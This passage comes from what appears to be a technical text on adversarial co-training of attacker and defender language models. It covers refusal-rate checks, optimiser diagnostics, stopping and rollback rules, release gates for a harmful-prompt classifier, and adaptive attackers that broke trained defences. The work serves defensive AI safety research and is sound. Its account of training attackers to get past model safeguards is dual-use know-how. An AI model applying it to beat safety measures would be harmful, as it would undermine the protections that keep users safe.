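The set of harmless requests must be large enough to detect a rise in refusals. Tava used 56 and allowed refusals to rise by at most five percentage points, or two extra refusals. A defender that had started refusing one harmless request in ten would still pass this test about 7% of the time.

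For agents, the equivalent test is whether they finish the user's task while under attack. On AgentDojo, the model Wang and colleagues used had an attack success rate of 22.2% and completed 53.6% of tasks under attack. Adding a filter called Prompt Guard 2 lowered the attack success rate to 16.4%, but it also lowered task completion to 47.4%. Their co-trained agent lowered the attack success rate to 6.2% and raised task completion to 66.5%.

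### Records from the optimiser

Optimiser logs add almost no overhead and can show whether the attacker or the defender is training badly before the next evaluation. Each model needs its own logs, since an average over both can hide a failure in one. The suggestions in this table are inferred from how each quantity works, and few experiments have tested them in co-training.

| Record | Sudden change | Likely cause | What to try |
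|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Jumps | A bad batch or a very large KL penalty | Inspect the batch; clip the gradient; take smaller steps |
| Gradient norm | Falls almost to zero | That side has stalled, or every attempt earns the same reward | Use graded rewards or a different opponent |
| Share of steps shortened by norm clipping | Rises towards 100% | Usual gradients now exceed the threshold | Raise the threshold, or lower the learning rate deliberately |
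| Share of tokens affected by ratio clipping | Rises | The model is moving too far on one batch of texts | Take fewer steps per batch or smaller ones |
| KL from the reference model | Jumps | General drift, or a few tokens that the model has made very unlikely | Lower the learning rate; return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Share of groups with a learning signal | Falls | One side is winning almost every exchange | Change the mix of tasks or train the losing side first |

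The average KL in the log of Tava's second study is only an estimate of how far the new attacker has moved, because it is calculated from tokens that the attacker wrote before the update. Recording the median as well would show whether most tokens had changed or only a few.

The learning signal depends on the success rate. If each of $G$ attacks on the same request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

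$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With $G=16$, the chance that a group has a signal is about 50% for $p=0.042$ and nearly 100% for $p=0.4$. These were the typical success rates at the start and end of Tava's first study, where the measured share of groups with a signal rose from 39% to 89%. The measured shares are lower because some requests are much harder than others. At $p=0.99$ the chance falls to 15%, so a low share can mean that the attacker is either winning or losing, and we need the success rate to tell which.

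A task can also give one model a useful training signal and the other none. In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker gets a high reward for a task that the agent fails on every attempt, but the agent learns nothing from it. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight in both models' updates to tasks on which the agent's results vary. On Agent-SafetyBench, this lowered the attack success rate from 22.9% to 17.8%. Weighting only one model's updates lowered it further, to between 14% and 16%, but the agent did worse on ordinary tasks than when both models' updates were weighted.

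A controller can also use these records to choose which model trains next. Sidheekh and colleagues gave a small controller the ratio of the two gradient norms, running averages of both losses and the estimated duality gap. On the grid of clusters and on MNIST, the controller's schedule reached good results sooner than the usual schedule of five discriminator steps per generator step.

None of these records would have revealed the loss of diversity in Tava's runs, so diversity needs a measurement of its own.

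### When to stop, go back or release

Practitioners looking at a noisy curve can always find a reason to train a little longer. Tava therefore fixed a stopping rule before training began. After every attempted attacker update, the run would stop if any of these conditions held:

- More than 20% of the training attacks were invalid in each of the last three attempts. An attack counted as invalid if it was too short, too long or began with a refusal.
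- The share of test requests on which at least one of eight attacks succeeded had previously reached 50%, but was at most 10% at each of the last four checkpoints.
- The system had skipped each of the last six updates for lack of a learning signal, meaning fewer than 64 usable attacks out of 1,536.

Requiring several bad results in a row keeps one unlucky sample from ending a run. The second condition also relies on the defender being frozen, because a fall from 50% to 10% against a defender that was still learning could mean that training had worked.

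No run met any of the rule's conditions, and at most 2.9% of the attacks at any trained checkpoint were invalid. The rule detects an attacker that has stopped functioning, but Tava notes that passing it doesn't rule out a loss of diversity. It also sets no limit on refusals, which Tava checked separately every four rounds.

Tava planned to keep stopped runs in the results rather than restart them from an earlier checkpoint. That makes sense in an experiment, because replacing failed runs would make the method look more stable than it is. A developer who wants a working model has good reason to return to an earlier checkpoint, as in the weight-reset method for one-step training.

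A rollback should normally restore both models and their optimiser states. In the product game, for example, a pair that starts at $(1,0)$ is near $(0,1)$ a quarter of a lap later. Restoring only the defender puts the pair at $(1,1)$, 41% further from the saddle point. Restoring both returns it to $(1,0)$, but the same updates would then produce the same lap, so training should normally resume with something changed, such as the learning rate or the mix of opponents.

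An earlier checkpoint is sometimes a better one to keep than the last. A cautious choice is the defender whose worst result against any attacker in the table of saved models is highest. In the run with progress, that is defender 3. In the cycle, all three defenders have the same worst result, 60%, so choosing a different checkpoint doesn't help. The final score should come from attacks that weren't used to choose the defender, because the winner of several noisy comparisons tends to look better than it is. The best attacker may come from a different stage of training than the best defender. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attackers and their checkpoints, under controlled access, for later tests.

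A release gate is a set of conditions that a retrained model must meet before it replaces the current one. In *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a talk at SecWest in October 2026, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described a release gate for a classifier that blocks harmful prompts. Automated agents attack the live classifier, and both the harmful prompts it misses and the legitimate ones it blocks go into its next round of training. The new version ships only if it catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts and keeps false alarms within a set limit. The agents also found wrongly blocked prompts that offline tests had missed.

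The limit on false alarms matters because harmful prompts are usually rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include about 100 harmful ones, and raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% blocks about 1,000 more legitimate ones.

A gate is harder to pass if it includes kinds of tasks the model never trained on. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held out one data set from each area, such as web search, and left agentic coding out of the robustness training entirely.

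### Attackers who adapt afterwards

Every test so far uses attackers that exist before the defender is finished. A real attacker can study the finished model and change tactics until something works. In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, adaptive attackers repeatedly broke defences that had withstood the attacks used in training.

For example, Wallace and colleagues used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every OpenAI production model since GPT-5.2, yet the final GPT-Red still reliably broke models up to GPT-5.5. The training curves for those models could not have shown this weakness, because that attacker didn't exist yet.

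The closest substitute is to freeze the chosen defender and train a new attacker against it, with a stated budget of queries and computation. If 300 independent attempts by that attacker all fail, its true success rate is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to that attacker and budget, so a stronger attacker would need a new test.
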